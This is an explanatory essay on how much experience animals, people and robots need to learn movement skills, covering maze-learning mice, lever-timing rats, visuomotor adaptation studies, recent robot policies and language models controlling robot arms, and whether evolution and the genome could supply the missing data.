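Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze of tunnels and left the animal alone for seven hours (*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, 2021). The tunnels forked six times between the entrance and each of 64 dead ends, one of which had a spout that released a drop of water. All ten thirsty mice found the spout within 2,000 seconds. The shortest route required six correct choices among three options (two ways forward and one back), or 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits. Early trips to the water could take hundreds of moves between junctions. After about ten rewards, the rate of wrong turns had fallen to roughly a third, and late in the night about three-quarters of the trips were perfect.

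When the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees, any scent marks in it pointed to the wrong dead end, but three of four mice still went straight to the water, so they had not simply followed a scent trail. At least five of the ten thirsty mice also improved abruptly. For one of them, direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze suddenly became five times as frequent. A learning rule that makes a tiny adjustment after each reward would probably not produce such a jump.

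However, a mouse that learns the labyrinth in ten rewards has had far more than ten experiences. It makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour and needs up to an hour to learn the route. It therefore acquires about 0.005 bits per decision, which is about 60 times the rate of the mouse at the wheel, whereas the ratio per reward is 12,000. The smaller ratio is the better guide for robotics, because a robot that wanders around uses up time and hardware whether or not it finds anything. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a reconfigurable maze in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. Their mice solved a complex route within a few rewards, and computer modelling suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice were building a model of the maze.

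Some of the mouse's speed is probably inherited. Mice burrow, so a network of tunnels is a natural place for them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that all 19 mice that explored the maze chose their turns by nearly the same rules. The mice tended to keep going forward, alternate left and right, and prefer a side branch to the straight corridor. The strength of these preferences varied by only about 3% between animals. A simulated mouse with the same preferences explored about 87% as efficiently as a real one, compared with 60% for a simulated mouse that turned at random. The researchers suggest that the rules may be genetic.

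Most of the mice also found their way home on the first attempt. On their first deep trip, they walked to a dead end, wandered about, and then took the direct route out through six junctions. An animal choosing at random would manage this once in 729 tries. The preference for side branches helps, because on the way out the correct turn is always into the side branch. Escape seems to depend on a similar mixture of innate preference and learning. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learn which route to shelter is shortest by exploring before any threat appears, but do not have to learn to prefer a short one.

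Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that lacked the neocortex and the hippocampus, which researchers usually credit with fast learning and memory. These mice also learned the maze and remembered it for weeks. They learned more slowly, mainly because they explored less efficiently. Their brains had developed without these structures, so other regions may have taken over some of their functions. Even so, the result suggests that evolutionarily older parts of the brain can support fast learning about places.

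The labyrinth mice could already run and turn, so they only had to learn where to go. We need a different experiment to find out how much practice a new movement takes.

### Fourteen thousand presses of a lever

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trained rats to press a lever, wait 0.7 seconds and press it again for a drink of water. Kawai, Markman and colleagues designed the task to require precise timing but no dexterity (*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, 2015). At first the rats earned water for a wide range of pauses. A computer kept adjusting the range so that 30% to 40% of attempts earned a reward, which narrowed it as the rats improved (Poddar, Kawai and Ölveczky, *A Fully Automated High-Throughput Training System for Rodents*, 2013).

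Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that each of the dozen rats in the study took 10,000 to 15,000 trials to learn the task. Learning was slower in a later experiment from the same laboratory, described in Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*. The comparison rats needed 18,620 trials on average to bring their mean pause within 10% of the target with little variation, and the number differed greatly between rats. Training lasted about a month, which is about fifty hours on the schedule Poddar and colleagues describe, with two hours a night and one day off a week.

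Each rat learned to fill the 0.7-second pause with its own routine, such as scratching the wall, rather than by counting. It repeated that routine almost identically every time. Ölveczky assumed that the rats never knew the task was about timing. They had to discover a sequence of movements that rats don't normally make, and their only feedback was a drop of water when they came close.

For comparison, the two-armed robot system cited in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* needed about 8,000 demonstrations per task. The robot was shown the solution and the rat had to find its own, so this does not mean the robot learns better. It does show that an animal with a working body and months of experience moving can need as many trials as a robot when a new movement is different enough from what it already does.

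Kawai and colleagues also removed the motor cortex, the part of the cortex most closely linked with movement, from some of the rats. Rats that had already learned the sequence performed it as before on the first day back. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training never learned it, even after many months of training. Ölveczky concluded that the motor cortex trains deeper parts of the brain, which then store the skill and carry it out. Wolff and colleagues silenced only the motor cortex neurons that send signals to one of those deeper regions, the dorsolateral striatum. Those rats also failed to learn, and some were still failing after 60,000 trials.

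These experiments separate the learning algorithm from what an animal has learned with it. They also support premise 3, that the difference lies in the learner, with an extreme case. Two rats with similar bodies and the same training can get completely different results if one lacks part of the machinery for learning. But the operation may have removed useful priors along with the learning algorithm, and even the intact rats learned inefficiently.

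### Why some tasks take thousands of trials

Meister offers two explanations for the slow cases. One is that the animal finds the rule implausible. He argues that if a mouse considers a rule 1,000 times less likely than a link between a smell and food, it should require evidence 1,000 times as strong, which could take thousands of trials. But evidence from separate trials multiplies, so an ideal reasoner would overcome that doubt in about ten trials of a two-choice task. A mouse that follows the correct rule always gets the reward, while a mouse that guesses gets it half the time. Each success therefore doubles the odds that the rule is right, and ten in a row raise them by a factor of 1,024.

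So the mouse must also learn very little from each trial. Meister suggests this is because most of the brain's activity during such an experiment has nothing to do with the task, and accidental patterns compete with the real one. For example, a mouse might feel an itch on the side where the water appeared three times in a row, and for a while the itch would seem to predict the water's location.

Because people can talk, they can learn a task's rules without trial and error. A teacher can explain a card game in minutes, and the student then ignores every other hypothesis about the rules, while a monkey would need months to learn them. Much of the human advantage on a new task could therefore come from the information in instructions, which a count of practice trials leaves out.

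The other explanation concerns how the brain represents events. On the usual account, a connection between two neurons changes according to the activity of those two neurons and sometimes a chemical signal, such as one that marks a reward. This rule is much more limited than the algorithms that train artificial networks, which can adjust each connection in light of all the others. But the brain can still learn in one trial if each event has its own neuron. For example, when a mouse turns left at a junction, the neuron for that junction and the neuron for "turn left" fire together once, the connection between them strengthens, and the mouse turns left there next time. If each neuron takes part in many events, the memories interfere with one another.

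On this view, fast learning depends on whether the brain already has a suitable code for the events in a task. Some codes, such as the retina's sensitivity to edges, come from the genome. Others develop slowly through experience, without any reward. To test this, Meister proposes choosing a task that animals usually learn slowly and letting an animal spend weeks with its stimuli and choices before linking them to a reward. The test is whether the animal then learns the task much faster.

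The learning-rule reading of the argument attributes the animals' advantage to the procedure that adjusts connections in the brain. If Meister is right, that procedure is more restricted than the one engineers already use, and the advantage comes from the prior instead.

### Reaching with a rotated cursor

Adults can adjust a movement they already know within minutes. In a common experiment, a person slides a pen across a tablet to move a cursor to a target on a screen that hides the hand. The computer then rotates the cursor's path, for example by 60 degrees. The first reach misses, and the person corrects the aim over the following reaches. In a force-field experiment, a person holds the handle of a robot arm while reaching. The arm pushes the hand sideways, and the person learns to push back.

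In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) tested whether practice with many such disturbances would help people learn a new one. One group made 800 reaches under rotations chosen at random between −90 and +90 degrees, with a new angle every eight reaches. The rotations averaged zero, so a person who learned only the average would have learned no rotation. A control group reached without any disturbance. Another group practised a mixture of rotation, stretching and skewing, with enough plain 60-degree rotations to match the number the rotation group met. All the groups then faced a constant 60-degree rotation.

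The rotation group adapted faster than the controls. The group that had practised mixed distortions did about as badly as the controls, even though it had encountered 60-degree rotations before. When the rotation switched to 60 degrees in the opposite direction, the controls did worse than they had the first time, because what they had just learned interfered. The rotation group had much less interference.

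Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, explain why it helps to learn the whole family of disturbances. If the hand moves x sideways and y forwards, a general linear distortion moves the cursor ax + by sideways and cx + dy forwards. A learner has to find all four numbers, which takes at least two reaches in different directions. In a rotation by an angle θ, a and d both equal cos θ, b equals sin θ and c equals −sin θ, so someone who knows that the disturbance is a rotation has to find only the angle, and one reach is enough. A learner who does not know that the distortion is linear has far more possibilities to rule out.

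In their own experiment, some participants made 304 reaches under varied rotations, then 40 normal reaches to clear any leftover habit. All participants then met a new rotation of 60 degrees. Depending on whether they had to report their aim, those with the practice corrected by an average of 39 or 50 degrees over the first eight reaches, and those without it by 7 or 13 degrees. Choosing the right correction to within about 10 degrees, out of a range of 180, takes roughly three bits of information. That puts the practised adults closer to the labyrinth mice than to the lever rats.

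Almost all of the improvement came from deliberate aiming. Before each reach, half of the participants said where they intended to aim, and their stated aim accounted for nearly the whole correction. Unconscious adjustment was about the same with and without the practice. The practised group had learned a strategy of aiming to one side of the target by the right amount, and they carried it out with a reaching skill they already had from childhood.

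In a second experiment, Bond and Taylor gave some participants practice with a cursor that moved too far or not far enough. This did not help with a rotation, which they corrected by about 10 degrees, compared with 15 for people with no such practice and 43 for people who had practised rotations. The review *Structure learning in action* describes a similar limit in walking. Walking on a treadmill in a variety of distorting lenses made it easier for people to walk round obstacles in a new test, but wearing the lenses during a balancing exercise did not. Similarly, infants who learn to judge slopes while crawling have to learn again when they start walking.

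### People against known algorithms

If people had an exceptional learning rule, they should beat computer learners on the same task. Kim, Mostafa and Tweed (2017), in *The order of complexity of visuomotor learning*, trained 12 people to shoot at targets and compared them with simulated learners that used three types of algorithm. A zeroth-order algorithm makes small random changes and uses the results to decide which to keep. A first-order algorithm, the kind engineers use to train most neural networks, finds the direction of change that reduces the error fastest. A second-order algorithm also accounts for how that direction will shift as the learner changes, so it can take larger and better-aimed steps.

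People learned faster than the best zeroth-order learners but slower than the second-order ones, and the results against first-order learners were mixed. Each person completed 24 test blocks, and Kim and colleagues ran each simulated learner through the whole experiment a million times, so chance variation in the simulated results is not a concern. The human sample is small, though, and the task is simple. Second-order methods also require a great deal of computation in networks with billions of parameters, so a robot's policy could not easily use one in full. Still, the speed of human learning on this task falls within the range of existing algorithms, which is evidence against the claim that the human advantage comes mainly from a better learning rule.

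Known algorithms can also produce the advantage that Braun and colleagues found. In *Structure Learning in Motor Control*, Weinstein and Botvinick (2017) trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of recent events, to predict where a cursor would go when a simulated arm moved. A separate planning program used these predictions to compare possible movements and choose the best. They trained one copy of the network on rotations only and another on the mixture of rotation, stretching and skewing. Each copy received 2,000 three-second recordings of random arm movement, or 100 minutes in total.

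The researchers then froze the parameters of both networks and tested them on 60-degree rotations. The network trained on rotations adapted within a few reaches, although only its memory could change. During training, it had learned to infer the current rotation from its first few observations. The network trained on mixed distortions adapted much less well, but the difference disappeared when the researchers gave both networks five times as much training data.

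An ordinary training method thus produced a network that learned new cases quickly after varied experience, and the broader family of cases required more of that experience. The network looks very sample-efficient on the final test alone, but it had already seen 100 minutes of movement, or 500 for the broader family. The model does not show that people learn this way, and Weinstein and Botvinick did not try to match the human results exactly. Bond and Taylor's finding about deliberate aiming also suggests that people were doing something different on this task, since they could report what they were doing.

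### Skills that stay slow

People also learn some things as slowly as a rat learns a lever task. Meister's golfer hits about 100 drives a day for five years, and ends up able to land a ball from 100 yards within five yards of the hole. A circle with a radius of five yards fits about 1,600 times into the area the golfer could reach by hitting the ball up to 200 yards in any direction, which gives the figure of 11 bits. This overstates the learning in that even a beginner aims roughly towards the hole, but understates it in that the ball lies differently each time and the golfer must learn to handle each case. The learning rate is also an average over five years, and a beginner probably improves faster in the first month than a professional does in the fifth year.

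Reaching a high standard at golf or the cello takes years, even for an adult with two decades of skilled hand use. A coach can explain the golf swing in an afternoon, but it is hard to make the same movement every time. Ölveczky similarly observes that a beginner's tennis serves vary widely, while an expert's are nearly identical. Knowing the structure of a task helps much less with this kind of precision than with choosing where to aim a cursor.

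Animals and adults can therefore learn a new skill in a few trials when it builds on abilities they have inherited or acquired. The labyrinth suits a burrowing animal, and the rotated cursor suits an adult who can already reach and has just practised other rotations. When the task doesn't build on such abilities, as with the rat's lever sequence, learning takes thousands of trials. An adult who takes control of a robot arm mainly has to learn how hand movements correspond to gripper movements, which is much closer to adapting to the rotated cursor than to learning the golf swing.

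## How much data do robots need now?

An adult learning to steer a robot arm has already had two decades of practice at moving things, so the comparable robot is one whose policy has many skills and must learn one more. Most leading policies now learn this way. Engineers first train one large network on recordings of many tasks, often from many robots, and then teach it a particular job. The data a robot needs can therefore be put at 270,000 hours or at a minute and a half, depending on whether the figure includes the earlier training.

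### Four counts

The biggest figures are for pretraining, when a policy learns from a broad mixture of recordings before it is given a specific job. The robotics start-up Generalist announced in November 2025 that it had trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Physical Intelligence had used about 10,000 hours, from seven kinds of robot doing 68 tasks, for π0, published in late 2024. Collections of first-person human video have grown too. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, an essay in favour of such video, lists collections from 829 hours (Apple's EgoDex) to 100,000 hours (Build AI's Egocentric-100K). It argues that a collection's value depends on how many distinct situations it covers. Egocentric-100K comes from 14,228 industrial workers, an average of only about seven hours each.

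Adding a task to a pretrained policy takes far less data. According to the π0 paper, the simplest tasks needed five hours of additional demonstrations and the hardest needed 100 or more. When Physical Intelligence released the policy for others to use in February 2025, it reported that one to twenty hours of data had been enough for a variety of tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a policy small enough to run on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

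The academic system in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* needs only one demonstration per task. In a new scene, it retrieves the stored demonstration that fits best, uses its cameras to position the gripper relative to the object as in the recording, and replays the recorded movement. People demonstrated all thousand tasks in under 24 hours, or less than 90 seconds per task on average.

A policy learned from demonstrations often fails too frequently to be useful, but trial and error on the real robot can make it much more reliable. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, then let the robot practise while a person watched and took over when it went wrong. The policy learned from both its own attempts and the corrections. Most tasks, such as fitting a memory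 module into a computer's circuit board, took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice.

The fourth count is of tasks that a model attempts with no training on them. The main example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that also takes images. The testing project RoboCurve used it to control a real arm, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心 describes the results in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tested the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sixteen tasks with two-armed robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on controlling a simulated humanoid.

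Some of the most impressive results fit none of these headings, because the developer publishes the success rate without the data behind it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which controlled a humanoid's arms and hands on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. The company reported a 96% success rate but not the number of attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

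| Count | System and task | Experience | Success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | GEN-0, general object handling | 270,000 hours | No rate per task | Prediction error on unseen recordings |
| Pretraining | π0, 68 tasks | About 10,000 hours | Varies by task | Real robots |
| Adding a task | π0, simple jobs to the hardest | 5 to over 100 hours | Varies by task | Real robots |
| Adding a new robot | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, various tasks | Under 200 examples | None in the announcement | Real two-armed robots |
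| Adding a task | Retrieval and replay, 1,000 everyday tasks | One demonstration each | About 78% | Real robot, about 2,000 attempts |
| Making a task reliable | Practice with human corrections, precise assembly | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours | Close to 100% | Real robot, 100 attempts per task |
| No task training | GPT-6 Astra, block into a bowl | None | 95% | Real arm, 20 attempts |
| No task training | GPT-6 Astra, puzzle piece into its slot | None | 10% | Real arm, 20 attempts |
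| No task training | GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 two-armed tasks | None | 41.2% | Real robots, 30 attempts per task |
| No task training | GPT-6.2 Astra, ten humanoid tasks | Five practice episodes per task | 61% | Simulation, 100 episodes |
| Not given | Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorting car parts | Not given | 96% | Production lines, number of attempts undisclosed |

The small amounts of data needed to add a task depend on the large amounts used in pretraining, and pretraining can be useless without the small addition. In ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, a robotics club at ETH Zurich tested an open policy from the chip company NVIDIA in simulation. The pretrained policy failed to pick up a drink can in all 20 attempts. After further training on a dataset for the robot being tested, it succeeded in all 20.

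### Language models that control robots

Engineers have used language models with robots for several years, but mostly as planners. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how in 2022 Google's SayCan system split jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software produced the movements. A year later, Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, which could produce movements itself, but its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

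GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, works without a separate stage of this kind. It uses camera images to specify where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. It briefly held first place on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised policies including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Using a robot arm that costs about $150, it painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with a good result after five attempts.

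RoboCurve's two results show the limits of this ability. Astra put a block in a bowl, which tolerates an error of a few centimetres, 19 times out of 20. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot, which requires the robot to feel its way at the point of contact, only twice in 20 tries. Astra is also slow, and Williams reports that it pauses for seconds to think before each movement. According to 机器之心, when someone connected it directly to a four-legged robot that needed 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds.

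The humanoid test is more demanding, and Artificial Analysis designed it partly to measure learning. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had to perform in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

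Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Like every other model, it also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks would account for 40 of its 61 successes, leaving 21 in the other 60 episodes. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there. So the models did best where the hard part was working out the answer, and worst with awkward or flexible objects.

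新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports the same pattern from another simulated test. Four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the researchers added a hint to hold it by the handles. When the researchers removed only the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.

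A model's performance also depends heavily on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a pretrained controller. It concluded that frontier models could not control humanoid robots without such a controller. When a language model walks a humanoid across a room, much of the balance may therefore come from a smaller program, usually one trained in simulation, where large amounts of practice are easy to generate.

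These limits are moving quickly. On XDOF's test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored more than twice that two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best policy on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that this policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold first and second place in Playground's index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

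Language models also change how robots use demonstrations. Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which then did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. Researchers at Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned this into a method, RoboICL. They leave Astra's parameters unchanged, show it a few demonstrations when the task begins, and keep a running record of the robot's recent actions and their results, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会* (2026). The learning happens in the model's working memory, much as Weinstein and Botvinick's network adapted to a rotated cursor while its parameters stayed frozen. The model learns from the demonstrations, but they add nothing to a count of its training data.

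### What the models saw in pretraining

A model with no training on a task can still have relevant experience from pretraining. Vedder, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, says that Astra is the first publicly released model of its type pretrained on both human video and teleoperation recordings, and that the result is a large improvement over earlier models.

OpenAI's own account is vaguer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the European Union requires, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It describes the video as publicly available spoken, narrated, instructional and general-interest material, used partly through transcripts and captions. The summary doesn't mention robots, and it leaves blank the box for data other than text, images, audio and video.

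The two accounts can both be true. The summary also mentions private datasets from third parties, which include video, and data that OpenAI and its suppliers create to improve the model on a wide variety of tasks. Teleoperation recordings could fall under either description. But nobody outside the company can say how many hours of robot data Astra was trained on, or whether it would control an arm as well without them. This matters for the argument about algorithms, because if Astra learned to move a gripper mainly from text and ordinary video, robots may need much less robot data than companies assume. If it learned from a large private collection of robot recordings, its success is evidence for collecting more.

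### Robots that learned in minutes

Before these models, a few robots learned to move from very little experience. Marjaninejad and colleagues (2019) built a two-jointed leg that three motors moved by pulling on tendons. The leg first jerked at random for five minutes while a computer recorded each command and the movement that followed. A small neural network learned from these recordings which commands produce which movements. The program then tried different repeating movements to find one that pushed a treadmill along, and used the results of each attempt to improve the network.

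The leg began without a model of its own mechanics, but its designers had made the task easier in other ways. A frame held it over the treadmill, so it never had to balance. The program searched only among repeating loops, each described by ten numbers, and the distance the treadmill moved gave it a clear score after every attempt. Finding ten numbers is a far smaller problem than finding the parameters of a policy that takes camera images as input.

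In 2022 two groups had a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, learn to walk in the real world without practising in simulation. In *DayDreamer*, by Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, the robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, then to withstand pushes in about ten more minutes. It learned this quickly by rehearsing with a learned world model. In *A Walk in the Park*, by Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, the robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes without a world model, using a known type of reinforcement learning algorithm with carefully chosen settings.

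Here too, much of the solution was in place at the start. Electric motors held each joint at the angle the policy set, so the policy didn't have to learn to control force. In *DayDreamer* the reward came in stages, first for being upright, then for straightening the legs, and only then for moving forward. In *A Walk in the Park* the policy could move the joints only within a limited range around a standing pose. The robot had full strength from its first minute, and four legs make balancing easier than two.

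Even so, an hour is far less than the roughly 350 hours that an infant spends moving in its first six months of walking. The infant learns much more in that time, including how to judge slopes and gaps, and has a weak and growing body. But for a steady gait on easy ground, premise 2, that robots need far more experience than animals to learn the same skills, is false. Like the foal, the robot walks on its first day because most of the work was done earlier, in the robot's case by engineers.

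### A person and a robot with the same new arms

In handling objects, where robots are supposed to be far behind, one robot model adapts to a new body with about as many hours of data as a person needs. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar pair of robot arms within hours. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, which is at most a little over three hours of data if each lasts a minute. The comparison is fairly close because both already know how to handle objects and mainly have to learn how a new body responds.

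The hours aren't of the same kind, however, because the policy learns from examples in which a person has already worked out the movements, whereas the person has to find them alone. The resulting skills also differ. After an afternoon with the controls, a person can attempt almost any task the arms permit. DeepMind demonstrated its policy on a selection of tasks and gave no success rates, so it is hard to say how far its skill extends beyond the examples.

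The gap is larger on harder tasks. Someone who knows how to fold laundry needs perhaps five hours to learn to fold it through robot arms, while π0 needed 100 hours or more for its hardest tasks, about twenty times as long. This ratio is rough because nobody has timed the person on π0's own tasks, and the person would probably still be clumsy after five hours. But it is far smaller than the gap between people and language models, which need a hundred thousand or a million times more text than people do.

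Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid would allow a cleaner comparison. A person could take the same five practice episodes per task through the robot's camera, then be tested on the same ten new scenes. If most people could then load the dishwasher, they would clearly need less additional data than the robot to learn a new task, and neither the robot's body nor its cameras could explain the difference.

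### Reliability and variety

A success rate measured over a few attempts is imprecise. Nineteen successes in twenty attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Even a well-measured 96% may be too low for a factory, because a robot that handles a thousand brackets a day would make forty mistakes, which someone has to find and correct. Playground's threshold is lower, at 80%. A job with five steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, would succeed about once in three attempts.

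Long runs are more informative than averages over short trials. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that a policy that had practised on the real robot, with human corrections, made espresso drinks for thirteen hours. Together with the results of Luo and colleagues, this suggests that a modest amount of real practice can make a robot reliable at one task. These results don't show whether the practice has to start again for every task and every kitchen.

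Handling varied tasks and conditions is the harder problem. The system that learned a thousand tasks from one demonstration each succeeded about 78% of the time on those tasks and 68% on tasks it had not seen. It replays a recorded movement, so it can't correct itself if the object slips halfway through. The language models in the test that 新智元 describes all scored lower when the researchers added noise to the camera images or covered part of the lens.

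Companies often hope that robots at work will supply the missing variety. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* is sceptical, because a robot that does the same job every day records much the same data. Homes are an exception, since robots there keep encountering new objects and situations, and companies such as 1X can have a person take control remotely when a robot gets stuck. The essay calls even this an "excruciating" way to collect the right data.

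### Science rich and data poor

Vedder calls robotics "science rich and data poor", the opposite of Patel's diagnosis. He bases this on the history of language models, arguing that since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, changes in architecture have mattered less than training objectives, data and scale. Nearly every new web page contained something the models had not seen, and robotics has no such supply of new data.

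He still sees a need for reinforcement learning after imitation, because people can't go on correcting a policy by hand for every new task. He is confident that the way to make it work is to have policies practise in simulations built from recordings of the real world. He works for a company that has invested heavily in large-scale imitation, so his view is not neutral, but the results from language models fit it well. Systems not designed for robots overtook the specialised ones after a large increase in general training, which may have included robot data.

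Vedder and Patel are partly answering different questions. Vedder asks what limits robots given existing learning algorithms, whereas Patel asks whether a better algorithm would need less data. More data could be the quickest route to useful robots even if Patel is right about what is possible. A system that learned new tasks from little data, without a huge pretraining set or a lot of structure from its designers, would be evidence that algorithms are narrowing the gap between robots and animals. None of the systems in the table clearly does this. Replay from one demonstration relies on a hand-written procedure, GPT-6 Astra was trained on more text and video than any person could see in a lifetime, and DeepMind has not said how much data its policies learned from.

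## Could evolution have supplied the missing data?

Robots get a head start from pretraining and from their designers, and animals may inherit one from their ancestors. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that moved badly tended to leave fewer descendants, and today's animals inherited the genes that survived. Some people call this evolutionary pretraining, by analogy with AI models. If they are right, a foal or a child looks efficient only because we count its own experience and leave out that of its ancestors. Premise 3, that the difference lies in the learner and not in the experience available to it, would then be misleading at best.

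Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, makes the fullest case for this view. One system that answered questions about images had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To match that within a year, a child would have to get an answer every three seconds, day and night. Many researchers concluded that children must have a much better learning algorithm, one that needs no labels. Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks that even this could not be the whole explanation, because some animals have no time to use such an algorithm. Squirrels jump from tree to tree within months of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He describes two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which changes the genome over generations, with the number of offspring as the score. The inner loop is learning within one life. When an artificial network starts from random parameters, its training has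 to replace both loops.

Zador also explains when selection should favour inherited skill. He imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults do equally well, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Selection favours learning when the world changes too fast for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit an interest in trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Gravity and the animal's own body plan change very slowly, so by this reasoning we should expect inheritance to help most with movement.

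### What fits in a genome

The usual objection is that the genome is too small to store the missing data. Patel wrote in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the human genome is 3GB, while leading AI models take up terabytes.

The genome is smaller than that. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four letters, which takes two bits, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Patel's figure is four times too large because it counts a whole byte for each base pair. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Storing their strengths at only one bit each would take about 24,000 times the capacity of the genome.

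Zador calculates a wider gap because he also counts the bits needed to specify which neurons connect. Picking one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so 100 trillion connections take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. Very small brains don't have this gap. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a complete table of which neurons connect would take at most 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

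Human genes therefore cannot store a trained network in the way a file stores a model's parameters. Patel's alternative, that evolution selected the settings for learning within a lifetime, is plausible, but it leaves open how much a good starting point can reduce the experience needed. A short rule can also specify a very large network, such as Zador's example of a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Another of his examples is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. This description is also short, but finding the network takes an enormous amount of computing.

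### What a million bits are worth

Learning theory offers a way to put a value on a small inheritance. Suppose a learner sees a series of independent cases and settles on a rule, h, that fits all of them. The Occam bound gives a number of cases, m, that is sufficient for the learner to rely on the rule:

m = (1/ε) × (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)

Here ε is the error rate we will accept on new cases, and δ is the chance we will accept that the guarantee fails. P(h) is the probability the learner gave the rule before seeing any cases, and ln is the natural logarithm.

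A rule with an error rate above ε fits m cases in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). We require e^(−εm) to be at most δ × P(h) for every rule h, where P(h) is the rule's prior probability. The prior probabilities add up to no more than one, so the total chance that some bad rule fits all m cases is at most δ. Solving the inequality for m gives the formula.

If a rule takes L bits to describe, a natural choice for P(h) is 2^(−L), which makes ln 1/P(h) about 0.69 L. With ε at 0.01, each bit of description then adds about 69 cases to the bound. If an animal inherits a million bits of correct structure, the part it still has to learn is a million bits shorter, and the bound falls by about 69 million cases. At one case per waking second, that is more than three years of experience. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, about one part in 6,200 of the genome's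 capacity.

So the capacity objection does not settle whether evolution could have supplied the missing data. A genome can be far too small to hold a trained network and still greatly reduce the amount of data an animal needs to learn.

However, the bound gives a sufficient number of cases, and a learner may need far fewer. Large neural networks often learn from many fewer examples than a bound of this kind gives when computed from their number of parameters. The 69 million is therefore a reduction in a guarantee, not a measure of the experience an animal saved. The bound also assumes independent cases, whereas one moment of a movement closely resembles the next. The inherited structure also has to be correct, because a learner that starts out favouring the wrong rules needs more cases.

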